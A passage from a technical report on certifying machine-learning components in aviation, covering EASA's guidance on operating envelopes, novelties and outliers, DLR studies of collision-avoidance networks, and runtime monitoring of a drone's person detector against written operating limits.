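| SA-03 | Set metrics, targets, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that design assumptions still hold |

### Before the system enters service

Under DA-03, developers who are training the model and revising the envelope should detect and *remove* inliers, detect and *manage* novelties, and define outliers so that they can detect and manage those too. Deleting an inlier loses nothing because its value is wrong, but a novelty is accurate data and may be the only evidence that the envelope is incomplete.

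Kaakai and colleagues doubted that a monitor could detect novelties in operation. DA-03 is also easier to meet because it applies during development, when developers usually have the right answer for every example and can look for patterns in the errors. Finding such patterns is harder in unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels. EASA limited its draft of Issue 02 to supervised learning. In the final version, it also covers unsupervised learning, but warns that developers have no labelled data to help them identify parameters and should study the identification of outliers carefully.

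DA-07 is the main opportunity to notice a missing parameter before anyone flies with the system. Experts should review whether the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete, including conditions that developers can only describe in words, such as the weather, the time of year or the airspace structure. Completeness is harder to check than a range that somebody has written down, because the experts have to think of something that isn't on the list. EASA names experts in system integration and component development. A pilot who regularly flies from hot, high airfields may belong to neither group but would probably be the first to mention temperature, so applicants would do well to invite one.

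DA-02 lists monitoring the envelope separately from detecting out-of-distribution data. EASA is less careful about the distinction in its guidance on safety assessment. It notes that checking the envelope's limits could be relatively simple for a few sensor values but much more complicated for images or language, and suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator for the difficult cases. But a discriminator compares an input with the training data, so it could accept the cloudburst in the stop-sign car example if the training set included similar pictures. It would be safer to check each parameter that has its own sensor, even when the model's input is an image, and use the discriminator for the rest.

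The response depends on which limit the input exceeds. If the input is outside the component's envelope, the component should continue to deliver the intended behaviour by other means. If it is outside the operational domain of the whole system, the intended function is no longer possible, and the system needs alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe.

EASA also asks applicants to classify their sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. An incomplete envelope and a region with too little training data are both epistemic sources. According to EASA, developers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by adding appropriate data to the training set.

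More data would fix a thinly covered region but not a missing parameter. If the take-off model does not receive the temperature, the difference between hot and cold days looks like random scatter, however many records there are. The developers might well classify this scatter as aleatory and add a safety margin. Before accepting large scatter as noise, they should check whether it depends on a signal the model does not receive.

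### What the system monitors and records

EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. A range check can be done on a single input, but checking the distribution requires many, so the system has to store past inputs or send them to someone who can analyse them.

Suppose the developers of a take-off component expected 2% of take-offs to be from airfields above 8,000 ft. An airline then moves one aircraft to a mountainous region, and 6 of its next 50 take-offs are from such airfields. Each take-off is within the altitude limit. But if the true share were 2% and the take-offs were independent, the probability of six or more in 50 would be only about 1 in 2,000. The airline is using the aircraft differently from how the developers expected.

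Objective EXP-06 concerns the component's outputs, and objective EXP-07 concerns its confidence in them. The applicant should also have the results of all this monitoring recorded. EASA distinguishes three purposes for the recorded data. Airlines use it to manage the safety of their operations, and applicants use it to check whether the system still behaves as designed. Official investigators use it after an accident, and only they need a crash-protected recorder.

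Records for routine monitoring should be detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation from expected behaviour and, as far as possible, before it. These records may not be enough to explain a novelty, because its cause is by definition something the envelope leaves out. EXP-09 is broader and covers any data needed to explain the behaviour afterwards, but nobody can list in advance the signals that will explain an unknown problem. The practical answer is to store far more data than the model receives. EASA notes that a separate recording system is often preferable, and an airliner's flight data already include the outside temperature, for example.

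Continuous safety assessment means analysing these records over the life of the product. Under SA-03, the applicant decides beforehand what to measure, over what period, and which results should lead to an investigation. Engineers should be able to use the data to look for a root cause and start corrective action.

### One novelty, from the recording to the new envelope

Suppose a component predicts how much runway an aircraft needs to reach a given speed, using only altitude and Mach number. On hot afternoons at high airfields, the aircraft needs 15% more runway than predicted. The EXP-05 check passes because both inputs are in range, and the EXP-06 check passes because the predicted distance is ordinary. The model's confidence is the same as on a cold day because its inputs are the same.

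For SA-03, the applicant has decided to investigate any quarter in which predictions are wrong by more than 10% on more than 2 take-offs per 1,000. One quarter has 31 such errors in 4,000 take-offs, or nearly 8 per 1,000. Engineers compare the errors with every signal on the flight recorder and find that 29 of them occurred on the 35 take-offs in air at least 20 K warmer than standard. The other 3,965 take-offs had only 2.

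The altimeter and the Mach meter were accurate and both values were within their limits, so the engineers classify the 29 take-offs as novelties.

The engineers then have to change something. If the error could make the aircraft unsafe, Part 21, the EU's existing rules for certifying aircraft, requires the manufacturer to investigate and report it. This can lead to an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to act by a deadline.

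EASA writes that a novelty "could be integrated to the ODD after analysis following the upgrade policy". The glossary doesn't define this policy, so applicants have to work out its contents from the other objectives. Adding a novelty to the ODD makes sense if the ODD changes in stages, though it otherwise seems odd to include data that by definition should have been outside it.

In the next version, the developers add temperature as a parameter, with an upper limit, and the component uses a conventional calculation for hot take-offs. Several of the objectives then apply again:

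- Under DA-03, the developers trace the new parameter to the operational domain. If that document also omits temperature, the system's engineers may have to correct it.
- Under DA-07, experts review the new limit and how it depends on altitude.
- Under two related objectives, DA-08 and DA-09, the developers pass any requirement that arose during their own work to the people responsible for the safety assessment. These people need to know that the conventional calculation will now be in use more often.
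- Under EXP-05, the monitor has to receive a temperature reading.

In a later version, the developers can add temperature as a model input, train the model on data from hot days and raise the limit. This takes much more work, partly because EASA expects applicants to evaluate performance across all pairs of envelope parameters. An envelope with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so adding a third parameter raises the number of pairs from 1 to 3, and adding a fifteenth raises it from 91 to 105.

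An upgrade policy should also cover the weeks or months before the new software is ready. The manufacturer could tell crews not to rely on the prediction above a certain temperature, which requires only a notice. The policy should name who is allowed to decide this.

### Moving an approved model to another airport

EASA also gives a table of the objectives that apply when an applicant reuses an approved model. One kind of reuse is a change of installation, for instance when a function approved for one airport needs approval for another. The developers should then concentrate on changes in the envelope's ranges. EASA writes that "a priori no new parameter is expected", and it expects no new validation under DA-07.

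This is a questionable default, because unstated assumptions often fail in a new place. Suppose a function was approved at a coastal airport where the temperature hardly varies. Its developers might never have needed temperature as a parameter, but they would need it at an airport on a high plateau with hot afternoons and freezing nights. The table calls for new data and new performance tests at the second airport, which might reveal the errors. But nobody has to ask the experts again whether the list of parameters is complete.

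The table is stricter about a change of application, such as reusing an aircraft detector to detect drones. Developers should then pay special attention to new parameters, and DA-07 applies. An applicant moving a model to a very different airport could reasonably follow the stricter column.

### Where EASA and the industry paper differ

EASA's definitions resemble those of Kaakai and colleagues but differ on edge and corner cases. Kaakai and colleagues define an edge case as one at the limit of a parameter's range, while EASA defines it as a value that occurs rarely in the parameter's distribution.

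Kaakai and colleagues classify a point at Mach 0.1 and 0 ft as an edge case for the take-off model because 0 ft is the model's lowest permitted altitude. But many airports are close to sea level. If 2,500 of 10,000 expected take-offs are from there, the point is nominal by EASA's definition, because the altitude is common and every aircraft passes through Mach 0.1 while accelerating. A point at Mach 0.2 and 8,000 ft is in the middle of the envelope, so Kaakai and colleagues classify it as nominal. If only 40 of the 10,000 take-offs are from around that altitude, it is an edge case by EASA's definition.

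This affects testing because EASA wants developers to identify edge and corner cases to prepare for work on the model's stability. A model is stable if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. A developer who looks only for rare values will find the regions where the model had few examples, such as 8,000 ft, but could miss a problem at 0 ft, where an altimeter that reads 20 ft too low would make every sea-level take-off an outlier. Developers should test both rare values and limits, whichever they call edge cases.

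EASA's definition of a corner case is also ambiguous. It requires at least two parameters whose values are rare "in the distribution for those parameters". This could mean that each value is rare on its own or that the combination is rare. Mach 0.38 at 0 ft might be an unusual combination of two common values, which would make it a corner case only under the second reading. EASA puts combinations outside the intended function in a further category, the infeasible corner case. Mach 0 at 15,000 ft would be one, though Kaakai and colleagues call it an outlier.

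Kaakai and colleagues also differ from EASA on outliers in training data. They want developers to exclude outliers, while EASA allows developers to keep them, cap them or sometimes remove them, depending on the effect on data quality. Keeping some records from just beyond a limit can help a model perform well near it. Capping is riskier. If a developer caps a Mach number of 0.45 at 0.40, the record pairs an input of 0.40 with the response that was right for 0.45, which turns an outlier into something very like an inlier.

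EASA defines an inlier as the result of an error "during data management". A wrong temperature that a pilot types in before take-off, as at Belfast, does not fit this definition, even though it is also a wrong value within the permitted range. The DA-03 work on inliers would not deal with it, so applicants have to cover such errors in the ordinary safety assessment.

### What is binding in late 2026

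Issue 02 is not binding. EASA writes that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and its objectives use "should" throughout. EASA may still refer to the material in a particular certification project, so an applicant may have to respond to it. EASA states that at first it will not accept any machine-learning component with software at the two highest assurance levels. The industry's draft standard sets the same limit.

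The binding rules are EU regulations, including the Basic Regulation on aviation safety and Part 21. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, amends the Basic Regulation through Article 108 (EASA, 2026). Neither the definition of a novelty nor the duty to manage one comes from these regulations.

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA describes the specifications as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice's full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also includes acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Acceptable means of compliance describe one way to meet a rule and are not themselves laws, so an applicant may propose another way if it can show that it works.

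EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. It lists the regulations on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those affected by the rulemaking task. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that it was still to come. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

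The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, EASA's category for advanced automation. Some of these would operate with no human user present, so they could not respond to an input outside the operational domain by alerting a pilot.

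The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late and now due at the end of December. A draft opened for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its June 2026 annual report. EUROCAE plans a supporting document for June 2027. Publication would not by itself make the standard compulsory, but the delay already affects EASA's guidance, because under DA-03 the definition of envelope parameters "should be the outcome of relevant industry standards".

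Until the final texts appear, applicants who use the word "novelty" in a certification document should cite the issue of the concept paper whose definition they follow. Regulators may also need to ask applicants how they look for missing parameters, since none of the questions EASA suggested for authorities in its conference paper covers this. Those questions include ones about the limits of the operational domain, edge cases and data drift.

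## Airborne collision avoidance and the limits of proving coverage

An airborne collision-avoidance system has only a handful of inputs, all of which the aircraft measures, calculates or already stores. If testing could ever show that an envelope has no missing parameter, it should be able to do so for this kind of system.

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, is on course to come too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that engineers compute in advance. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), examines two simplified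 open-source versions of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS, also called VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents.

VerticalCAS uses five values:

- the relative altitude, meaning how far the intruder is above or below
- the aircraft's own vertical rate
- the intruder's vertical rate
- the time left until the two aircraft are closest
- the previous advisory, which is one of nine

Each previous advisory has its own network. The network takes the other four values and computes a score for each of the nine advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to an order to climb at 2,500 ft/min or more. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

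### Checking every point in the table

For each network, the table has 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical rates for each aircraft and 41 times, or 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 points. Christensen and colleagues run the network on every point and, wherever it is wrong, store the correct advisory in a small second table. They call the combination a Safety Net. In the best designs, the networks are right on at least 97% of the points, and the second table corrects the rest. They train and test on the same data because the task is to memorise a known table, not to generalise from a sample.

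This guarantee holds only at the points of the table, but aircraft also fly between them. The 65 relative altitudes span 16,000 ft, so neighbouring values are 250 ft apart on average. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the original table. If the engineers who computed the table left out a condition that affects the best advice, the Safety Net reproduces the omission at all four million points.

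### Dividing the envelope into cells

Most systems have no table of right answers, so developers test a sample of conditions and must argue that the sample is complete. EASA expects the test data to cover the whole envelope but does not specify how to measure this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure and tries it on VerticalCAS.

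Developers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then study how the remaining parameters depend on each other and remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. Finally, they divide each parameter's range into bins. One bin from each parameter makes a cell, and a cell counts as covered once a tested scenario has passed through it. Coverage is the number of covered cells divided by the number of required cells, and the target is 100%.

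VerticalCAS has so few parameters that merging is unnecessary. Relative altitude has 100 bins of 30 ft, each vertical rate has 32 bins of 200 ft/min, and time has 60 bins of one second. The table below shows how the number of cells grows as parameters are added. The last row adds an invented parameter, the pilot's reaction time, with ten bins. The last column is calculated as if each simulated encounter visited 60 new cells, one per second.

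| Parameter added | Bins | Total cells | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude and time | 100 × 60 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | 32 | 192,000 | 3,200 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | 32 | 6,144,000 | 102,400 |
| Previous advisory | 9 | 55,296,000 | 921,600 |
| Pilot's reaction time | 10 | 552,960,000 | 9,216,000 |

Every new parameter multiplies the work, so developers have a strong reason to leave parameters out. Stefani and colleagues use 192,000 cells because they give the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate only one bin each. They argue that the previous advisory keeps the advice consistent over time but does not describe the geometry of the encounter. The intruder flew level in all their simulations.

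Two constraints then remove cells. One is a limit on how much altitude the aircraft can close in the time τ that is left:

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

Here 1,500 ft is the edge of the envelope, 3,200 ft/min is the aircraft's highest vertical rate, and 100 ft is the vertical separation below which the researchers count a near collision. With 6 seconds left, h_max is 420 ft, so an intruder 900 ft above is too far away for a near collision. With about 26 seconds or more left, the constraint keeps the whole altitude range. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's altitude. Together, the two constraints reduce the number of cells from 192,000 to 76,416.

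Data from earlier simulations, 1.97 million rows in all, covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Low coverage was to be expected, because nobody had designed the simulations to fill cells. The useful result is the list of 74,415 cells left empty in the smaller set, each of which developers can turn into a new scenario.

The percentages depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. The same data would cover at most 0.11% of all 55 million cells, even if the simulations had visited each of the 6,455 cells with all nine previous advisories.

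The second constraint probably discards some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues write that the constraints discard none. An aircraft moving away from the intruder is safe only if it keeps moving away, and a faulty network could order it back toward the intruder. Suppose the aircraft is 200 ft below the intruder and descending slowly, with 8 seconds left. If the network wrongly orders a climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft per second, the aircraft could be close to the intruder's altitude just as the two pass. The constraints also removed 4,454 of the 6,455 cells visited in the simulations. Many of the removed cells were probably states that the aircraft reached by following an advisory, where a wrong reversal would be especially harmful.

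### How often the data visit each cell

One visit is enough to cover a cell, so full coverage is compatible with a very uneven data set. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare data from the same earlier experiments with the distribution they would expect for each parameter. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

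D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the expected share of the data in bin x and Q(x) is the actual share. If developers expect half the data in each of two bins and get 90% and 10%, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure, so this data set fails although both its bins contain data.

The relative altitudes filled 89.65% of their 100 bins but had a divergence of 1.04. Most were within 500 ft of zero, whereas the expected distribution spread across 2,800 ft in each direction. The same altitudes were "good" by a second measure, Cramér's V. Experts set the expected distribution by judgement because the researchers had no operational data to derive it from. A developer who reports such a result should therefore justify the expected distribution as carefully as the data.

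### Why full coverage cannot rule out a missing parameter

Suppose the intruder is 300 ft above, the aircraft is flying level and 20 seconds are left. If the intruder is also level, the two pass 300 ft apart. If it is descending at 900 ft/min, it loses 300 ft in that time and they collide. Both encounters have the same relative altitude, the same vertical rate for the aircraft and the same time left, so they belong to the same cell, out of 192,000. A single test with a level intruder covers that cell, so the method never requires a test with a descending one.

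This holds for any parameter that the count omits. Coverage depends only on the parameters that developers chose to count, so it can reach 100% even if some other condition had the same value in every test. Using smaller bins or running more tests under that same condition does not help. Full coverage therefore cannot show that an envelope is free of novelties.

In VerticalCAS the omission was deliberate, and the network does receive the intruder's vertical rate. But the coverage figure would be the same if nobody had noticed the omission, as with the temperature missing from the take-off envelope.

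Developers can still use the cells to search for missing parameters. Stefani and colleagues advise developers who merge parameters to split the merged ranges again temporarily and look for new safety-critical behaviour. Developers could extend this check by rerunning covered cells while varying everything else in the simulator. If the correct advisory changes within a cell more than its bin widths can explain, the coverage count is missing a parameter. This check would quickly show that the intruder's vertical rate was missing, but it could not reveal a condition that the simulator does not model.

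### Deriving the envelope for PYCASX

Another approach is to search more widely for parameters before testing starts. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues at DLR, applies its procedure to PYCASX, a Python system that combines VCAS and HCAS and connects them to a flight simulator.

The researchers begin with a plain description of who will use the system and where. They turn this into a table of operating conditions for the whole system and identify which functions the networks perform. They then decide which conditions matter for those functions, and leave out terrain because a separate system warns about it. VCAS needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so relative altitude replaces absolute altitude.

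The researchers then look for conditions that are missing from the table. They consider the sensors and add satellite position error, which they assume to be zero. They diagram everything involved in an encounter and add the pilot's reaction time. They also search an existing data set but find no further conditions.

The paper counts 16 parameters in the resulting envelope for HCAS, although its table lists 18. The MLEAP consortium's earlier envelope for the same task has six: the time left, the distance, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The additions include each aircraft's type and how quickly the aircraft carrying the system can turn. They matter because the best advice for an airliner may not suit an aircraft that manoeuvres differently.

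If HCAS is meant only for encounters between aeroplanes, a helicopter with ordinary values for all six parameters is a novelty under the MLEAP envelope but an outlier under the DLR envelope. In the DLR case, the system can detect it from the intruder's radio broadcasts. The table lists no data source for the turning capability, so an engineer would have to check this capability before installing the system.

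The envelope permits only one reaction time, 0 seconds, a value taken from earlier work. No pilot reacts that fast, so, read literally, every encounter with a human pilot is an outlier. At 1,500 ft/min, a delay of 5 seconds reduces separation by about 125 ft, which is more than the 100 ft that defines a near collision in the coverage study. Including the parameter is still better than leaving it out, because a reviewer can see the assumption and object to it.

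The procedure relies on people thinking of the right conditions, and the table rests on the assumption that any condition it does not list has no effect. The researchers say that developers must validate this assumption afterwards. The table also cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, so it includes combinations of values that such a range would exclude. It leaves the distribution blank for every parameter that can vary, because developers have yet to collect the necessary data.

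A longer list also makes full coverage harder to reach. With 16 parameters and ten bins each, there would be 10¹⁶ cells. The framework paper called the six-parameter envelope insufficient. Six months later, Safety Nets, by Christensen and colleagues who had all worked on the framework, adopted the shorter list and treated the two as equivalent in the respects that mattered. This choice let them derive the ranges directly from aviation standards. It also limited the envelope to the networks' own inputs, which made an exhaustive check possible.

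### Building the envelope from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues derive envelopes from data, using recorded conditions as anchor points, so they don't need a written list of limits. A new condition's affinity to one anchor is exp(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the anchor in multiples of the anchor's kernel width. The affinity is 0.61 at one width, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels than those with close neighbours, so that a lone record has little influence.

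The researchers set the threshold for the combined affinity by holding back some records and choosing a value that should reject at most 10% of future records of the same kind. For VerticalCAS, the threshold was 0.9923. A condition one width away from each of five anchors has a combined affinity of 0.991 and fails, while a condition one width away from each of six has 0.996 and passes.

The method rejects conditions far from all the anchors, even if they are unlabelled. To test how much labelled examples help, the researchers declared one region of VerticalCAS off limits, where the relative altitude is within 300 ft and no more than 8 seconds are left. The algorithm narrows the anchors' reach around labelled examples, and adding examples from this region cut the share of test points wrongly accepted there from 4.2% to 0.55%. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all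 the data, accepted 55%. The correction is certain to work only at the examples themselves, so the method may still accept a dangerous region that nobody sampled.

VerticalCAS also has a known envelope, so the researchers could check the method's results against it. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known envelope. But the method accepted only 59% of the test points inside that envelope, because the simulations had never reached large parts of it.

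The intruder's vertical rate was zero in every record. The researchers dropped it because a constant value adds nothing to the distance between two records. That is correct, but the resulting envelope has no limit on the intruder's vertical rate. An intruder descending at 900 ft/min gets the same affinity as one in level flight, although the data contain no descending intruders.

The four DLR studies of VerticalCAS treat this intruder differently:

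| Study | Treatment of the intruder's vertical rate | Intruder descending at 900 ft/min |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Net | 39 values from −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min | Inside the envelope, with nearby points checked |
| Coverage by cells | One bin | In the same cell as a level intruder |
| Expected distributions | Only 0 ft/min permitted | Outlier |
| Envelope from data | Dropped | Accepted if the other values are familiar |

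In the last row, the descending intruder is a novelty if the envelope is supposed to contain only conditions that the data support. The network may still give the right advisory, because its training table includes descending intruders. But a developer who relied on the derived envelope would have no evidence from the recorded encounters that it does.

Recorded values are easy to handle. Developers should keep every constant as a written limit, in this case "intruder level", and flag any departure from it, which makes the descending intruder an outlier. This does not work for conditions that nobody recorded. In the earlier DLR simulations, for example, software flew the avoidance manoeuvres, so there was no pilot reaction time to record.

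### Whether a learned envelope merges two kinds of input

An envelope learned from data largely fails to distinguish outliers from out-of-distribution inputs. The known envelope for VerticalCAS ends at a relative altitude of 3,000 ft, so an intruder 3,500 ft above is an outlier. An intruder 2,500 ft above may be within every limit but still out-of-distribution, because it is unlike anything in the simulations. Both can get a low affinity, and the affinity alone does not show which limit, if any, the input exceeded.

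An outlier should go to the backup, but the network may already be right on an unfamiliar input inside the limits. The derived envelope rejected 41% of the test points inside the known envelope, so a monitor that treated every rejected point as an outlier would often withhold legitimate advice.

The method can also reject familiar inputs. For HCAS, it treats bearings of 179° and −179° as 358° apart when they are 2° apart. It could therefore treat an encounter as unfamiliar even if it is nearly identical to a familiar one on the other side of ±180°.

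The merger is incomplete because the affinity ignores how often each condition occurs. The algorithm removes repeated records before placing the anchors, so a condition that occurred a thousand times shapes the envelope no more than one that occurred once. Developers would need to compare the frequencies separately, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

They can distinguish outliers from unfamiliar inputs by checking the written ranges first and then the affinity. But the descending intruder passes both checks if neither includes its vertical rate.

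## A drone that checks its own operating limits

An aircraft needs a sensor for every parameter to check written ranges in flight, and its designers have to decide what happens when a reading is out of range. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind at DLR and flew it on a drone, as they describe in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The drone stood in for an air taxi approaching a landing pad in a city. Its camera pointed straight down, and a neural network detected people in the pictures. If anyone is on the pad, the air taxi has to abort the landing and may have to land elsewhere.

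### The aircraft and its envelope

The drone has six rotors and carries a computer that runs the detector on up to 15 pictures a second. The detector, YOLOv7-tiny, is a small version of a common object-detection network and draws a box around each person it finds. The team trained it on public aerial pictures made for search-and-rescue research and on pictures from their own earlier flights.

| Parameter | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the detector | Source of the reading | Why it matters |
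|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | GPS altitude minus a terrain map | Size of people in the picture |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Velocity from a flight controller | Motion blur |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | The aircraft's attitude | Perspective |
| Location | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | GPS position | Plain, uniform background |

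The researchers used the available training data and their engineering judgement to set the detector's limits. The aircraft's operational domain also requires daylight and good weather, but the envelope monitor has no rule for either.

The location limit, unlike the other three, makes many unforeseen pictures less likely. Inside the zones the background is mostly bare airfield, whereas outside them the camera would see trees, cars and houses. The limit does not prevent pictures of snow, or of a vehicle that someone parks on the pad.

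The monitor's readings come from a second flight controller that does not steer the drone. The messaging software needed an experimental version of the controller's program, and the team did not want the drone to go down if that program crashed.

The camera-angle reading depends on an assumption about how the camera is mounted. For two test flights, the team tilted the view by 45°. They presumably tilted the camera on its mount, since a drone cruising at 5 m/s does not lean that far. Unless someone had entered the mounting angle, a monitor that receives only the aircraft's attitude would then report a nearly level camera, and that reading would be an inlier.

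### From a written limit to a rule

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, show how to turn the same drone's limits into rules that a computer can check. An engineer enters the limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. For altitude, the file contains limits of 20 and 50 m and warning levels of 25 and 45 m. A program translates each number into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor data. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) lists earlier uses of RTLola on DLR's research drones and on an electric aircraft built by Volocopter.

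The translated altitude rules are:

- `alt < 200.0`: below the lower limit
- `alt > 230.0`: above the upper limit
- `alt < 205.0`: lower warning
- `alt > 225.0`: upper warning

The numbers are 180 higher than the written ones because the drone's log gives altitude above sea level, while the envelope uses height above the ground, and the site is 180 metres above sea level. The log also records altitude in millimetres, so someone has to convert the unit.

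Suppose the log contains the value 227,400, which means 227.4 m above sea level, or 47.4 m above the ground. The reading is above 225 m but not above 230 m, so the monitor issues a warning and the detector's results remain valid. If the drone climbs another 3 m, the reading becomes 230.4 m, the upper-limit rule fires and the picture is an outlier for the detector, though not for the aircraft, which may fly at up to 100 m above the ground.

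If the engineer forgets to convert millimetres, every reading exceeds 230 and the alarm never stops, so somebody will notice. Choosing the wrong column could be harder to spot. The log also records altitude above the ellipsoid that GPS uses to model the Earth's shape. In central Germany, this figure is roughly 45 m more than the altitude above sea level. With that column, a drone 3 m above the pad would read about 228 m and pass, while one at an acceptable 40 m would fail. Engineers currently match envelope parameters to log columns by hand, so they should test each rule with the drone at a known height.

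The researchers ran the generated rules on logs from the drone and from a flight simulator. In the simulator, a Boeing 737 started inside its limits, and a script changed the autopilot's targets to push it outside them. The rules detected violations in the logs. These results are good evidence that the translation works, but the experiments did not test whether the limits are in the right place.

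Four separate ranges also leave out how the parameters interact. Blur depends on how fast the ground moves across the picture, which is roughly speed divided by height. At 10 m/s, this is 0.2 radians per second at a height of 50 m and 0.5 at 20 m, and both combinations are inside the envelope. All the test flights inside the limits were at 5 m/s and at least 20 m, so none exceeded 0.25. RTLola can compute new values from its inputs, so an engineer could add a rule that limits the ratio of speed to height.

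### Readings close to a limit

A GPS altitude can easily be wrong by a few metres. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) extends Lola, the language on which RTLola is based, to allow for such errors. The method divides a sensor's error into a fixed calibration offset and a random part that changes with every reading. Each reading then stands for a range of possible true values, and a rule fires when a large enough share of that range is beyond the limit. The share is 65% in the paper's example of a warehouse robot.

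Suppose the drone's altitude reading has an offset of up to 2.7 m and a random error of up to 0.3 m. At a reading of 49 m, the true height is then between 46 and 52 m. Only a third of that range is above the 50 m limit, so the rule does not fire. It starts to fire at readings above 50.9 m, when the drone could be as high as 53.9 m. To catch every violation, a developer has to set off the alarm as soon as any of the range is beyond a limit. The usable readings then run from 23 to 47 m, and the detector loses a fifth of its 30 m band.

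An analysis after the flight can be more precise because the calibration offset is the same throughout. Suppose one reading was 19.2 m and a later one 50.8 m. Neither sets off an alarm under the 65% rule. But the drone was within its limits at the first reading only if the sensor reads at least 0.5 m too low, and at the second only if it reads at least 0.5 m too high. These cannot both be true, so the drone must have broken a limit at least once. To do this in flight, a monitor would in general have to keep information about every past reading, and it would eventually run out of memory. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) therefore proposes an approximate method for live monitoring with bounded memory.

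### Turning image statistics into limits

None of the four envelope rules uses the picture itself. Torens and colleagues added a second monitor for that, which calculates four properties of every picture, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour.
- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels spread over the 256 possible grey values, and the researchers use it as a stand-in for contrast.
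- Edges is the share of pixels where the grey value changes sharply.

The researchers calculate the same properties for all the training pictures. They fit a beta distribution to each property, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. They cut off the ends of each curve, where there are too few training pictures to justify trusting the network.

For example, if the training pictures have an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fit gives a = b = 12. Cutting off 0.5% at each end leaves limits of about 0.25 and 0.75, so a picture with a brightness of 0.8 fails.

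The monitor checks whether four numbers are within range, instead of whether a picture came from the training distribution. An engineer could equally write these limits into the envelope, and a picture that failed the check would then be an outlier. Torens and colleagues also propose fixed limits on the same four properties, just to remove pictures of poor quality.

The replacement makes the monitor easy to review, because eight limits on four properties need much less assurance than a learned detector. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural out-of-distribution detectors from their comparison because such detectors need separate training and assurance, and even an envelope of their own.

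It also loses information. If a picture fails whenever at least one property is out of range, and each range excludes 1% of pictures like those in training, the monitor will reject between 1% and 4% of ordinary pictures. At 15 pictures a second, a 4% rate means more than one rejection every two seconds. Dario and colleagues later reused this version of the check on runway pictures.

A pair of limits also cannot exclude a gap in the middle of the range. If half the training pictures are dark forest and half are bright concrete, a picture of medium brightness passes the check even though the network was trained on almost no pictures of that brightness.

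Unusual combinations also pass. Suppose entropy and edges usually rise together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. A picture is 1.5 standard deviations above average in edges and 1.5 below in entropy, as might happen when a damaged camera adds speckle to plain concrete. Both values are well inside their ranges. To catch such cases, the researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account. For two properties that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from average, it is

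d = √((z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)).

The odd picture has a distance of 6.7, while a picture that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both properties has a distance of only 1.5.

The distance does not help identify what the picture contains. Shuffling the pixels at random would leave brightness, saturation and entropy unchanged, and only the edges value depends on how the pixels are arranged. A person lying under a grey blanket could produce the same four numbers as bare concrete. Detectors that use a network's internal values may be better at detecting differences in content.

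### What the test flights showed

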